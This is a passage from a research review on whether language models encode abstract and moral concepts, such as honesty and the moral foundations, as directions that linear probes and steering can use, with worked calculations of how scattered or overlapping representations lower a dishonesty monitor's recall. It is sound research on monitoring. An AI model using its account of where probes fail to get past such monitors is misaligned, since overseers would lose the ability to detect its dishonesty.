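Hendrikx and Beinborn then removed the labels and had a program sort the same scans into the two groups that best fitted the data. If the brain made a basic division between abstract and concrete concepts, one group should have been mostly abstract. But in every region, abstract concepts made up close to 48% of each group, the same as their share of the whole set. This doesn't rule out such a division, because scans are noisy and a program that must form exactly two groups may split them by some uninteresting property. It does show that a classifier can find a distinction that plays little part in how the signals are organised. Some other property separated the concepts more strongly, and a first look at the groups did not reveal what it was.

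## What theory predicts for a model trained on text

A language model learns words mainly from text. GPT-3, an early large model, trained on as much text as a person could read in about 20,000 years (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*). Psychologists' explanations for why people have trouble with abstract words therefore lead to different predictions for models.

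Dual-coding theory, for example, holds that people find abstract words harder than concrete ones because abstract words lack sensory support. A text-only model gets no sensory information about any word, so it lacks part of what makes "bicycle" easy for people. Since people have little sensory support for "justice" either, the model's disadvantage relative to people should be greater on concrete words.

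If people instead learn abstract words mainly through language, a model trained mostly on language should do well on them, and value concepts should be among its strengths.

A third explanation is that the meaning of an abstract word varies with its context. Training on more text does not remove this variation, because the text contains it. A model might therefore represent honesty along several directions, such as one for honesty in a marriage and another for honesty in a tax return.

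The sensory and language explanations are encouraging for monitors, but the context explanation is not. All three predictions rest on the assumption that whatever makes a word hard for people also makes it hard for a model.

### What a model misses without senses

Xu and colleagues had four models rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales and checked, for each scale, whether a model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with each other. In 16 of 28 comparisons on scales such as pleasantness and concreteness, they found no evidence that the model agreed less well. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of 20 on bodily movement.

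The sensory prediction was about concrete words, so this result doesn't confirm it. When Xu and colleagues sorted the words by concreteness into groups of 100, they found no credible overall link between a group's concreteness and the models' agreement with people. The models had trouble with questions about the senses whether the word was concrete or abstract. The sensory explanation also implies only that concrete words lose an advantage in a text-only model, not that the model represents abstract words well.

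Text also contains more sensory information than the prediction assumes. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The smaller model's sensory ratings correlated with people's at −0.16, and the larger model's at 0.73. Images can't explain the improvement, because both models are text-only. Ratings of bodily movement did not improve with size in the same way.

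Many newer models are also trained on images. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4, which was trained on images, outperformed the text-only GPT-3.5 mostly on scales closely tied to vision. The two models differ in many other ways, so this only suggests that images explain the improvement. Still, the sensory prediction is a poor guide to current models, since many are not text-only and the large text-only ones recover much of what they were predicted to lack.

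### How far language alone goes

A study by Chlapanis and colleagues challenges the language prediction more directly. They had 21 models list four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, as people had done in an earlier experiment, and sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and action, inner states and emotion, social content, and verbal association. The models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer answers about inner states and emotion. Larger models matched people no better than smaller ones. Across words, the best model's pattern correlated with the human pattern at only about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people.

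A second experiment included concrete words, and every model matched people better on those. Correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.53 for concrete words and from 0.16 to 0.36 for abstract ones. Both the sensory and the language explanations would predict a better match on abstract words.

However, these experiments measure which kinds of property a model mentions unprompted. Someone who responds to "justice" with "fairness" and "law" doesn't necessarily know less about justice than someone who responds with "anger". When the same models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, the best one reached a correlation of 0.76 with people. (The paper puts the human ceiling at about 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another.) On the group of dimensions that includes morality and emotion, every model, even the smallest, scored between 0.59 and 0.79. The models could evidently judge how strongly a word relates to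 morality and emotion, though they seldom mentioned inner states unprompted.

A monitor needs the information to be in the activations while the model is doing something else, but a model may work out an answer about morality only when someone asks. Chlapanis and colleagues therefore looked for sparse autoencoder features in two of Google's Gemma models at the point where the models were about to list a word's properties. For most dimensions, the best feature's strength had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with human ratings. Choosing the best of many candidates inflates these correlations. The result modestly supports the language prediction, although some of the features also responded to words outside their dimension.

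The analogy with people is also incomplete. Children learn "fair" partly by overhearing it, but also by using it and having their siblings correct their mistakes. In its main phase of training, a model learns from other people's arguments about fairness without taking part in any.

### Whether varied contexts produce scattered directions

Abstract words appear in more varied contexts than concrete words, by Hoffman's measure of semantic diversity. Wu and Bruch (2025), in *Uncovering Visual-Semantic Psycholinguistic Properties from the Distributional Structure of Text Embedding Space*, found a related pattern in embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a single list of numbers. They took the pieces of text closest to a word and counted the share whose own nearest neighbour was also in that group. This share tended to be higher for concrete words, meaning they sit in tighter clusters.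 Its correlation with concreteness ratings reached 0.58 for image captions, but only 0.31 to 0.39 for other text, such as web passages. Captions mostly describe visible things, so they probably exaggerate the difference.

Looser clusters don't necessarily mean separate directions. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) warns that abstract words may seem more variable partly because words differ in how many senses they have. For example, "right" can mean the opposite of left or an entitlement, such as the right to vote, and a monitor for obligations should ignore the first sense.

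Varied contexts might even produce a more general representation. *Contextual diversity during word learning through reading benefits generalisation of learned meanings* reports that people who meet new words in varied contexts are better at applying their meanings in unfamiliar contexts. Something similar could happen in a model, because if dishonesty has the same consequences in marriages and in tax returns, a single direction for both is an efficient way to predict what comes next. The same paper points out that, in ordinary text, words that appear in more varied contexts also tend to be more frequent and have more senses, so correlations alone can't show which of these matters.

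People's difficulty may also depend on the laboratory setting. *The neural basis of naturalistic semantic and social cognition* found that, when people followed a story, words with more varied uses produced no extra activity in the brain regions that select meanings. The earlier part of the story seemed to show which meaning applied. A model also always reads words in context, so it may have no difficulty with "honest".

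That would not necessarily help a monitor. *Concepts, Control, and Context*, which models how people process meaning, describes the view that a word's meaning changes slightly with each new context. If a model adapts its activations for "honest" to each situation, it may interpret every use of the word correctly, while the activations vary too much for a single probe to detect them all. Theory therefore doesn't settle how much the activations scatter, so experimenters have to measure it, as they have for truth and lies.

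### How concepts share space

A model probably needs many more concepts than an activation has dimensions, so the directions that represent them can't all be at right angles. The usual hypothesis in machine-learning theory is that the directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. This can work because any one piece of text involves only a few concepts.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write an activation as

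*x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m*

where each *a* is the direction of a concept and each *z* is how strongly the concept is present. A linear probe *w* for the first concept then gives

*w·x = z₁(w·a₁) + z₂(w·a₂) + … + z_m(w·a_m)*

The first term is the signal and the others are interference. If *w* is meant to detect dishonesty and *a₂* is the direction for fiction, every novel raises the dishonesty score when *w·a₂* is above zero.

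Garg and colleagues prove that a model can store a concept as a direction that a linear probe can't read accurately. Suppose at most *s* of the *m* concepts are present at once. An unrestricted decoder can recover them all from about *s* log(*m*/*s*) dimensions, but linear probes need roughly *s*² log *m*. Doubling the number of concepts present roughly doubles the dimensions the decoder needs and quadruples the dimensions the probes need. The result is about reading every concept in every combination, so it doesn't show that honesty in particular is hard to read. It also applies equally to abstract and concrete concepts.

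Which concepts tend to occur together may matter more. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) found that a network can arrange co-occurring concepts so that the interference between them is useful, since the presence of one is evidence for the other. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls overlap between related concepts structural interference and distinguishes it from incidental interference, which comes from a shortage of space. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of such an arrangement in a real model, Gemma 2 2B. Among about 16,000 sparse autoencoder features, those active in the same stretches of text lay close together far more often than expected by chance.

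By this reasoning, a direction for dishonesty probably overlaps with directions for fraud, crime and guilt. Suppose the directions for dishonesty and crime have a cosine of 0.5. A probe that uses the dishonesty direction will give an honest text about crime half the score of an equally strong case of dishonesty. A probe can instead use a direction at right angles to the crime direction, so that it doesn't respond to crime but keeps 87% of its response to dishonesty. To find this direction, a developer needs to include honest texts about crime in the training examples. Removing the response to several overlapping concepts at once may weaken the response to dishonesty much more.

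### When a concept gets a linear encoding

Concreteness may matter less for a model than for a child. In the data that *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) analyses, concreteness alone explains about 26% of the variation in children's word learning, and frequency alone explains 0.4%. Adding frequency to an analysis that already includes other factors raises the explained share from 36% to 42%.

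Frequency in the training data appears to strongly affect whether a model forms a linear encoding at all. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. They checked whether one linear formula could take the model from its activation for any musician to the right instrument, such as from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". They mainly measured how often an edit based on the formula changed the model's answer to a chosen alternative, such as "guitar".

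The success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often the two halves of a fact appeared together in the training text. In two models with six to seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the encoding was consistently close to linear once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 or 2,000 times on average. A model with one billion parameters needed about 4,000. These thresholds held regardless of when in training the pairs reached them, which makes it less likely that the encoding merely reflects a more capable model.

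Value words are unlikely to be too rare in the training text. One of the models was trained on about two trillion tokens, so a word that makes up one token in a million would have appeared two million times. However, Merullo and colleagues counted only pairs of names in factual relations, so their thresholds don't transfer directly to "honesty". A common word can also cover rare cases. Novels and newspapers describe many husbands and politicians who lie, but probably few coding assistants that misreport test results.

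In one of their exceptions, a model correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time, but the linear edit worked only 44% of the time. Each star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average. A model can therefore answer correctly without encoding the fact in a consistent linear way, so good answers to moral questions don't guarantee that a linear probe will work.

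A model may represent an abstract property as a direction because doing so helps it predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that detects one falsehood can better predict the next words. They trained small networks on sequences of two facts that were either both correct or both filled in at random. The networks first memorised the facts, and much later developed a linear separation between true and false sequences, even though the training data did not label them as true or false.

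The evidence that real text has this pattern is weaker. In a collection of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But an article can correctly report that an event did not happen, so this label does not mean that the article contains a false statement.

If the explanation is right, it should extend to value concepts, since a character who lies once will probably lie again. It could also lead a model to form several separate representations of one value concept. If lies about health predict more lies about health but barely predict lies in software reports, a model gains more from tracking the two separately.

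### Concepts that need more than one dimension

Some concepts may not fit on a single line. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) describes colours, years and dates as forming curves in the space of activations. A straight line can't keep the months in order and also put December next to January, for example.

The difference of means can fail when examples of a concept lie on a curve. If they lie evenly around a circle and the examples without the concept lie at the centre, the two averages are the same and their difference is zero, even though distance from the centre would separate the two groups perfectly. Harm varies in kind and severity, so it could in principle have a shape like this, but there is little evidence so far that many concepts do. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) establishes that some representations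 need several dimensions, but its search found few that people could interpret, and it leaves open whether such representations are rare or the search missed them.

### A worked example of scatter

A simple calculation shows what scatter would do to a monitor. It is idealised and says nothing about how any real model behaves. Suppose the activations vary in every direction with a standard deviation of one unit, which is the noise. A concept shifts them by 3 units, but in each of *k* equally common contexts it does so along a different direction, at right angles to the others. The best single direction for all the contexts is the average of the *k* directions, and along it the shift is only

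*3/√k*

For a shift of *S* units, the AUROC is Φ(*S*/√2) and recall at a false positive rate of 1% is Φ(*S* − 2.33), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. With one context, the AUROC is 0.98 and recall is 75%. With nine contexts, the shift along the best direction is 1 unit, so the AUROC falls to 0.76 and recall falls to 9%.

A concept that shifts activations by only 1 unit, always along the same direction, would give the same scores, so someone who saw only the single probe's results couldn't tell a scattered concept from a weak one. Running nine probes, one for each context, would not improve detection of the weak concept, but it would recover much of the scattered one, which is still at full strength within each context. Each probe needs a stricter threshold to keep the total false positive rate at 1%, and together the nine catch about 48% of cases.

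If the model represented the concept in a tenth context along a direction at right angles to the others, the nine probes would flag text containing the concept no more often than text without it.

Real directions for related cases would probably overlap. If every pair has a cosine of *c*, the shift along the best single direction is

*3·√((1 + (k − 1)c)/k)*

With nine contexts and a cosine of 0.5, this comes to 2.24 units, which gives an AUROC of 0.94. A concept with one direction has a similar AUROC, 0.98, but recall at a 1% false positive rate is 46% with nine contexts and 75% with one direction.

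## Studies that compare abstract and concrete concepts inside models

A direct test of whether models encode abstract concepts less cleanly than concrete ones would train the same kind of probe for concepts ranging from concrete to abstract, then check whether probes for the abstract ones score lower. Few studies vary abstractness, and most of those that do don't measure how well a probe detects each concept.

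### Models encode how concrete a noun is

Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, asked whether people and models group nouns in the same way, and how much concreteness matters. They showed 40 German speakers three nouns at a time, such as the German words for "body", "face" and "figure", and had them pick the one least like the other two. Together, the participants judged all 9,880 possible triplets of 40 nouns. The researchers measured how similar two nouns were by how often people kept them together, then compared these similarities with those between the models' lists of numbers for the same nouns.

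All 40 nouns came from one cluster of words with related meanings. Eight of the concrete nouns and eight of the abstract nouns had similar frequency, length and spelling, so a difference between these two groups is unlikely to arise because the abstract words are rarer or longer.

Two older systems, fastText and word2vec, which give each word a single fixed list of numbers, matched people best. Their correlations with the human similarities were 0.51 and 0.53, against 0.14 to 0.37 for three language models. To find out what concreteness contributed, Iaia and colleagues predicted each word's numbers from its concreteness rating and subtracted the prediction. This lowered the match with people by 20.6% on average. The largest drop was 26%, for word2vec, whose correlation would fall from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing frequency, length or spelling in the same way never lowered the match by as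 much as 7.6%.

The choice of words partly explains that contrast. Iaia and colleagues picked the cluster in which concreteness varied most and kept the matched nouns between five and nine letters long, so concreteness could affect the results more than length could. About four fifths of the match also remained after they removed concreteness. For the language models, they used the numbers a model looks up for each token before its first layer. These numbers don't depend on context, and a monitor wouldn't read them. GPT-2, the only one of the five models that writes text the way today's chatbots do, showed no significant match with concreteness ratings.

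In *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, Ghosh and Jiang (2026) studied activations in four newer models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. They gave the models 25,000 Wikipedia sentences and asked how concrete a particular noun in each one was, on a scale from 1 to 5. They recorded the activation at the last token of the question and trained a small network to predict the noun's published concreteness rating from it. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the model. When the question contained only the noun, the correlation was 0.98 for all four models. The models' written answers correlated with the ratings at only 0.58 to 0.70, though the models had no examples to learn the scale from and the small network had thousands.

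The lower correlation in context is to be expected, because the published ratings describe words on their own. The "chain" in "chain of events" is much less concrete than the chain on a gate, so a model that uses the rest of the sentence should depart from the ratings. The correlation peaked in the early layers and declined after that, which fits the idea that later layers add more of the context.

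The 0.98 may also be too high because the same nouns may have appeared in both the training and test data. The 25,000 sentences contain only 15,853 different nouns, with up to 20 sentences per noun. Ghosh and Jiang describe using 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, but they don't describe a rule for keeping all the examples of a noun in the same set. If they split the sentences at random, between 39% and 59% of the test sentences contained a noun whose rating the network had already seen in training. In the version without sentences, two questions about the same noun are identical and produce identical activations, so the network could reproduce the rating it had learned. Repetition can't explain the whole correlation, because the remaining nouns were new to the network, but a score on new nouns alone would be much better evidence.

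Both correlations also come from a network with three hidden layers, which can pick up patterns that no single direction captures. To test for a single direction, Ghosh and Jiang took the difference of means between nouns rated 4 or above and nouns rated 2 or below at every layer, then combined the results into the one direction that best fitted all the layers. They tested it on 500 pairs of sentences written by GPT-5.1, each pair using the same noun once literally and once figuratively, such as a rusty chain on a gate and a chain of events. From the middle layers onwards, the direction separated literal from figurative uses with an AUROC of about 0.90 in all four models.

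Both sentences in a pair contain the same noun, so the direction can't be detecting the noun itself, but it might be detecting the topic. In the paper's printed examples, the figurative sentences are about salaries, careers and companies, and the literal ones are about roofs, ladders and windows. Ghosh and Jiang acknowledge that their direction may carry other properties that correlate with concreteness.

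They also tested the direction on existing collections of idioms and metaphors, where its AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.93 to 0.96, so the earlier result can't be due to a quirk of GPT-5.1's writing. The AUROC was lower for metonymy, which uses the name of one thing for something connected with it (as when "the church" means its members), at 0.60 on one collection and 0.86 on another.

Steering along the direction changed what the models wrote. Ghosh and Jiang asked them to rewrite 100 figurative sentences, using a prompt that didn't mention style. Human judges found 67 to 75 of the steered rewrites literal, depending on the model, compared with 39 to 52 of the unsteered ones. Steering in the opposite direction made only 9 to 15 of 100 literal sentences figurative, compared with none without steering. Ghosh and Jiang didn't compare these results with steering along a random direction, so some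 of the effect could come from disturbing the model in any direction.

The evidence that concreteness occupies only one direction is weaker. When Ghosh and Jiang used two, three or four directions, the AUROC fell, and they concluded that the extra directions added noise. But they averaged the positions along the directions instead of fitting a weight to each. Adding a less informative direction can make an average worse, even if it would have improved a fitted probe.

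### Why a concreteness direction is not enough

A model can encode how abstract a word is without encoding its meaning well. People gave "untruthfulness" and "loving" the same average concreteness rating, so a perfect concreteness probe would give them the same score. In the extreme case, a model might have the same activation for every word rated below 2. A probe could still recognise these words as abstract, and its scores would still correlate highly with the ratings, but no probe could tell honesty from equality.

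Unlike the model in this example, real models use the two words differently. The example only shows that detecting abstractness and detecting a particular abstract concept are separate tasks. To compare abstract with concrete concepts, researchers would need to score each concept, for example by the AUROC of a probe for honesty and of another for bicycles, and then check whether the scores rise with concreteness.

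Iaia and colleagues could have come closer to this by measuring the match with people separately for abstract and concrete nouns, but they report it for all 40 together. Eight nouns make only 28 pairs, though, which is probably too few for a reliable comparison.

The concreteness direction matters for monitoring mainly as a possible confound. If a developer trains a probe on dishonest examples that discuss fraud and honest examples that describe kitchens and gardens, the probe may respond to any abstract discussion, including an honest one about tax policy.

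### Ratings on sensory and other scales

Xu and colleagues took a different approach, comparing models with people on 18 scales that varied the property being judged. Seven scales did not ask directly about the senses or movement, six concerned the senses and five concerned movement of parts of the body. Overall, models matched people best on the non-sensory scales, but there was a large difference between models. On all seven non-sensory scales, four of the six sensory scales and two of the five movement scales, Xu and colleagues found no evidence that GPT-4 agreed with individual people less well than people agreed with each other. GPT-3.5, Gemini and PaLM together reached that standard in 9 of 21 comparisons on the non-sensory scales and in none of the 33 others.

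When Xu and colleagues compared how whole sets of words relate to one another, the size of the sensory gap also depended on the model. For the two OpenAI models, the match with people was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower on the sensory scales than on the non-sensory ones, but 0.20 to 0.22 lower on movement. For the two Google models, it was 0.21 to 0.24 lower on both the sensory scales and movement.

The scale closest to a value concept was pleasantness, which measured how good or bad the thing named by a word is. All four models agreed with individual people better than individuals agreed with each other. A model could achieve this by reproducing the average opinion, which matches most people's opinions better than another individual's does. The scale also doesn't separate wrongdoing from other kinds of badness, such as that of an earthquake.

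These results compare scales rather than words, so they don't show that models represent "justice" better than "bicycle". Concreteness made no clear difference to agreement overall, but Xu and colleagues found some signs that agreement on the sensory scales was higher for more concrete words.

Chlapanis and colleagues had models list properties of both concrete and abstract words. GPT-5.4's correlation with people, for example, was 0.48 for 119 concrete words and 0.28 for 236 abstract ones. Disagreement among people can't account for a gap this large, because they found that agreement between two groups of people was 0.91 even for the abstract words.

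Both studies compared what models wrote, but a model may contain information that it doesn't use in its answers. The better scores of Ghosh and Jiang's small network suggest this. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which further training on some of the human sensory and motor ratings substantially improved the ratings a model gave. The training may have taught the model something new or helped it use information it already had.

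### Steering towards concepts of different kinds

In the largest experiment that sorts concepts by abstraction, *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to steer three models towards each of 150 concepts while the models answered 50 ordinary requests. They varied the steering method and strength, and produced 1.4 million replies. GPT-5-nano judged whether each reply displayed the concept and still made sense as an answer, and its judgements agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 600 replies. Fan and colleagues left out cases in which a model displayed the concept without steering.

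The study divided the concepts equally into low, middle and high levels of abstraction. In Gemma-2-2B, steering with the difference of means succeeded in 12% of attempts for low-level concepts, 30% for middle-level ones and 27% for high-level ones. The study also tested steering with directions from linear probes, and low-level concepts had the lowest success rate in all six combinations of model and method. The rates are low partly because they cover every steering strength tried, including many too weak to have any effect or so strong that they ruined the reply.

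This is weak evidence that models represent abstract concepts more strongly than concrete ones, because "low-level" here refers to the surface form of a reply, such as emojis, capital letters or exactly three bullet points. None of the low-level concepts is a concrete thing like a bicycle. The high-level ones include speaking as a lawyer or a teacher, but also mentioning music or cooking, and cooking is a concrete activity. The list contains nothing for honesty, harm or obligation. The closest entries are at the middle level, such as giving an explicit warning or framing an answer around privacy.

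Some of the low-level concepts are also hard to steer for reasons that have little to do with how well a model represents them. Steering adds the same direction at every token. This can make bullet points more likely, but it gives the model no signal to stop after the third. A reply that has to mention mathematics, by contrast, needs to do so only once. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a few of their concepts seem impossible to steer, and say they kept them to predict failures as well as successes. Middle-level concepts also did slightly better than high-level ones in all six combinations, so steering success did not rise steadily with abstraction.

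The three models have about two to three billion parameters each, far fewer than leading commercial models. Larger models may represent the same concepts differently, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a developer would find in them.

In another set of experiments, concepts were easier to steer when their representations lined up closely with the model's choice of words. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, built 24 families of questions, all with two possible answers and consistent wording. A model's output stage normally turns the last layer's activation into a choice of word. For each family, Billa applied this stage to activations from earlier layers and counted how often the correct answer scored highest. The best result at any layer predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. Steering towards a particular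 continent raised the probability of that answer by 0.77 in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. For questions about whether a number is odd or even, the increase was typically below 0.01.

Billa's method applies only to single-token answers, so it doesn't directly explain Fan and colleagues' results, but it shows how easily task differences can distort comparisons between concepts. When Billa compared five families that differed in format and number of possible answers, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. Fan and colleagues' concepts differ far more, from a single emoji to the tone of an entire reply.

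A monitor might detect a concept well even if steering the model, by adding the concept's direction to its activations, does little. In one family, which asked for the country that a capital belongs to, the output stage recovered the right answer from Gemma-2-2B's activations only 28% of the time at the best layer, but a small trained network recovered it every time. The activations contained the information, but not in a form that the output stage could read directly.

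Chlapanis and colleagues also steered a small Gemma model, using the sparse autoencoder features that best tracked human ratings. Holding the social feature at a high value increased the number of social properties by 14.7%. The same method increased inner-state properties by 9.4% and sensory properties by 5.3%. These results again go against the idea that abstract content is harder to steer, but the study used only one feature for each category, so the difference may reflect the choice of features.

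### What a matched comparison would need

None of these studies compares value words with concrete words of the same frequency and length. Iaia and colleagues came closest, with eight abstract and eight concrete nouns, but did not choose the abstract nouns for their connection with values.

Word frequency is a confound because it affects how a model encodes facts and perhaps concepts too. Word length matters because models split many longer words into several tokens, and a probe that reads only one token may miss part of the meaning. Words with several senses also complicate the comparison. A fair comparison would pair "harm" with a concrete noun that is about as common, as long and as ambiguous, and would use the same number of training texts for both.

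Comparisons of abstract and concrete words also need to match the words by part of speech. Ghosh and Jiang concentrated on nouns, and when they repeated part of their work with verbs such as "grasp", literal and figurative uses were harder to tell apart. Many words for wrongdoing are verbs, including "lie", "cheat" and "steal". If a researcher compared these with nouns such as "ladder", a difference in grammar could be mistaken for a difference in concreteness.

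A comparison would also need a third group of words that are abstract but unrelated to values, such as "theory" or "duration". If probes did equally badly on both abstract groups, abstractness would be the likely cause. If they did badly only on value words, the cause might be something particular to values, such as their emotional tone or how much people argue about them.

Even when the words are matched, labels for abstract concepts can be less reliable than labels for concrete ones. Nearly everyone agrees on whether a passage describes a bicycle, but people often disagree about whether one describes unfair treatment. Suppose 10% of the unfairness labels are wrong at random, in both directions. Even a perfect detector would then have a measured AUROC of only 0.90, while an equally good detector for bicycles would score close to 1. A researcher might conclude that the model represents unfairness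 less cleanly, when only the labels differ. Researchers could reduce this problem by having several people label each passage and comparing only the passages they agree on, but this would also remove the borderline cases, where a monitor's accuracy often matters most.

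## Probing models for moral values

Researchers who look for moral values inside language models usually take a list of values from psychology and find a direction for each one. Others probe for narrower targets, such as harmful requests or the truth of ethical statements. These studies cover many values but hardly any concrete concepts. They can show whether a model distinguishes loyalty from fairness, but not whether it does so less cleanly than it distinguishes bicycles from cars.

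### Five moral foundations

Moral Foundations Theory holds that people judge conduct by five partly separate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, which covers purity and disgust. A rival theory reduces all moral judgement to perceived harm. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the five foundations in seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, both before and after the further training that turns each model into an assistant.

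Yu and colleagues started from a published set of one-sentence scenarios, such as a girl laughing at another student who forgets her lines in a school play. GPT-5-mini wrote more in the same style, bringing each moral foundation to between 216 and 242 scenarios. Another 216 scenarios described breaches of ordinary social norms. For each foundation, they computed a direction at every layer by taking the difference in mean activations between its scenarios and the social-norm ones. They then tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

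In the seven models without assistant training, every direction separated posts about its foundation from non-moral posts better than chance. The median AUROC was highest for authority, at 0.61, and lowest for loyalty, at 0.56. The best model averaged 0.66 across the foundations. These AUROCs are far too low for a monitor, although the paper describes the directions as "highly separable". If a detector's scores for the two groups of posts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.61 catches less than 3% of cases at a false positive rate of 1%.

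Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because Yu and colleagues used the same posts to pick the best layer for each direction and to score it there. They also considered only layers where the moral posts scored higher than the non-moral ones. In the smaller Llama model, the non-moral posts scored higher at a third of the layers before assistant training and at 4% after it.

The test is hard, though, because a direction built from tidy single sentences has to work on Reddit posts, and only at the last token of each post. A probe trained on Reddit posts would probably do better. The low scores are therefore evidence that the directions have limited generality, and weaker evidence about how separable the foundations are within one kind of text.

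### Overlapping directions and scattered features

Some pairs of foundations were much harder to tell apart than others. Yu and colleagues measured how far apart two groups of posts were along a direction, in units of the spread within each group. In the smaller Llama assistant, sanctity and authority were 0.82 apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.72. Loyalty and authority were only 0.07 apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.52. The distance between loyalty and authority never exceeded 0.27 in the 14 models, so a monitor for disloyalty would probably also respond to defiance of authority.

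Moral Foundations Theory groups fairness with care, and sanctity with loyalty and authority. But in 12 of the 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, and sanctity was separate from the other four foundations. That sanctity is separate from care is some evidence against reducing all five foundations to harm. However, posts about purity and disgust may use unusual vocabulary, which would make them easy to separate regardless of what the model represents about morality.

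Yu and colleagues also searched the features of sparse autoencoders for four of the models. At every fourth layer, they took the ten features whose directions were closest to each foundation's direction. GPT-5.1 described the web texts that activated these features most strongly, and human experts checked the features it linked to a foundation. For care, they found features for graphic suffering, early childhood and online safety. The features for authority included government, official guidelines and job titles such as "assistant professor". They found no feature that they could confidently link to loyalty, and they attribute this to searching only 50,000 documents.

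Most of these features seem to track subject matter rather than moral judgement. One care feature in a Qwen model responds to descriptions of low-calorie food. A feature for government could help a detector recognise that authority is the topic, but it can't show whether anyone is defying authority.

The paper concludes that moral concepts are "distributed, layered, and partly disentangled". They are distributed because each foundation corresponds to many features. They are layered because the match between features and foundations peaks in the middle layers of the Llama models but near the first or last layers of the Qwen models. They are partly disentangled because many features fit one foundation in particular, even though the foundations' overall directions overlap. Concrete concepts may be just as distributed. For example, a model might represent bicycles through separate features for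 wheels, races and repair shops.

Steering gave more impressive results. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding the foundation's direction changed the model's answers to a moral questionnaire roughly in proportion to the amount added. Adding the sum of ten features usually had an even larger effect. But Yu and colleagues chose, from dozens of layers, the one where the answers changed most steeply in the expected direction, and they report no comparison with random directions.

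A better check used a questionnaire from a different theory of values. Steering models from authority towards care moved their scores as predicted in 76% of 84 cases, compared with about half expected by chance. These cases aren't independent, because two of the six scores combine others. Answers to a single question about political views moved as predicted in only 4 of 14 models.

### How much depends on the words

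The generated scenarios make it difficult to separate a moral foundation from the situations it appears in. For scenarios about emotional harm, GPT-5-mini was instructed to use strangers and leave out authority roles, so the resulting direction for care could partly reflect who is in the scene. Yu and colleagues checked length and emotional tone. Average lengths were similar, from 12 to 15 words, but tone varied, with loyalty scenarios the most positive and authority scenarios the most negative.

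A single word can also create an apparent difference between moral and other content. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) gave 14 models pairs of unfinished sentences that were about morality, about other norms or purely descriptive. When the sentences ended with "is morally", the median gap between the models' completions of the two sentences in a pair was 1.00 for moral pairs, 0.69 for other norms and 0.37 for descriptive pairs. Without the word "morally", the gaps were almost equal, at 0.71, 0.68 and 0.64.

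In an exploratory analysis, the difference between moral and other norms in the models' features also depended on the moral cue, regardless of its position in the prompt. The word "morally" may just fit the moral sentences best, or it may bring out something specific to moral content. Either way, a probe trained on text full of words like "morally" may do much worse on an ordinary report of a broken promise.

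### From definitions to events and decisions

*BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a probe trained on abstract descriptions of a value also works on concrete events. The study covered six models with three to nine billion parameters and ten values: patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest.

For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated ones. A language model explained each sentence in up to 80 words, and GPT-4o scored every word of the explanation from 0 to 6 for how strongly it brought the value to mind. Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict these scores from the activations and kept the best layer for each value. The scores look noisy. In the paper's example for patriotism, "patriotism" scored 6, but "loyalty" scored 3, the same as "this".

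In all six models, texts about a value got higher average scores from that value's probe than from the other probes. This held for new explanations, for stories and articles about concrete events, and for text in which a model reasoned about values. The results are evidence that the probes generalize, because a probe that had learned only the style of definitions would have failed on the stories.

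This is weaker evidence that the probes recognise values independently of the words used. The original sentences had to contain the name of the value, so the probes could have learned to respond to that word. Several of the printed stories also contain it, including one about a scientist whose work was sustained "not by courage" but by ego. To produce the reasoning texts, Zhang and colleagues asked each model to analyse a story "only from the perspective of human-value", which encourages it to name values. They don't compare the probes with a classifier that uses only the words.

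Average scores also can't show how often a probe would be wrong about an individual text. With 100 texts about one value and 900 about others, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the two groups' average scores would be statistically significant, but the AUROC would be only about 0.58.

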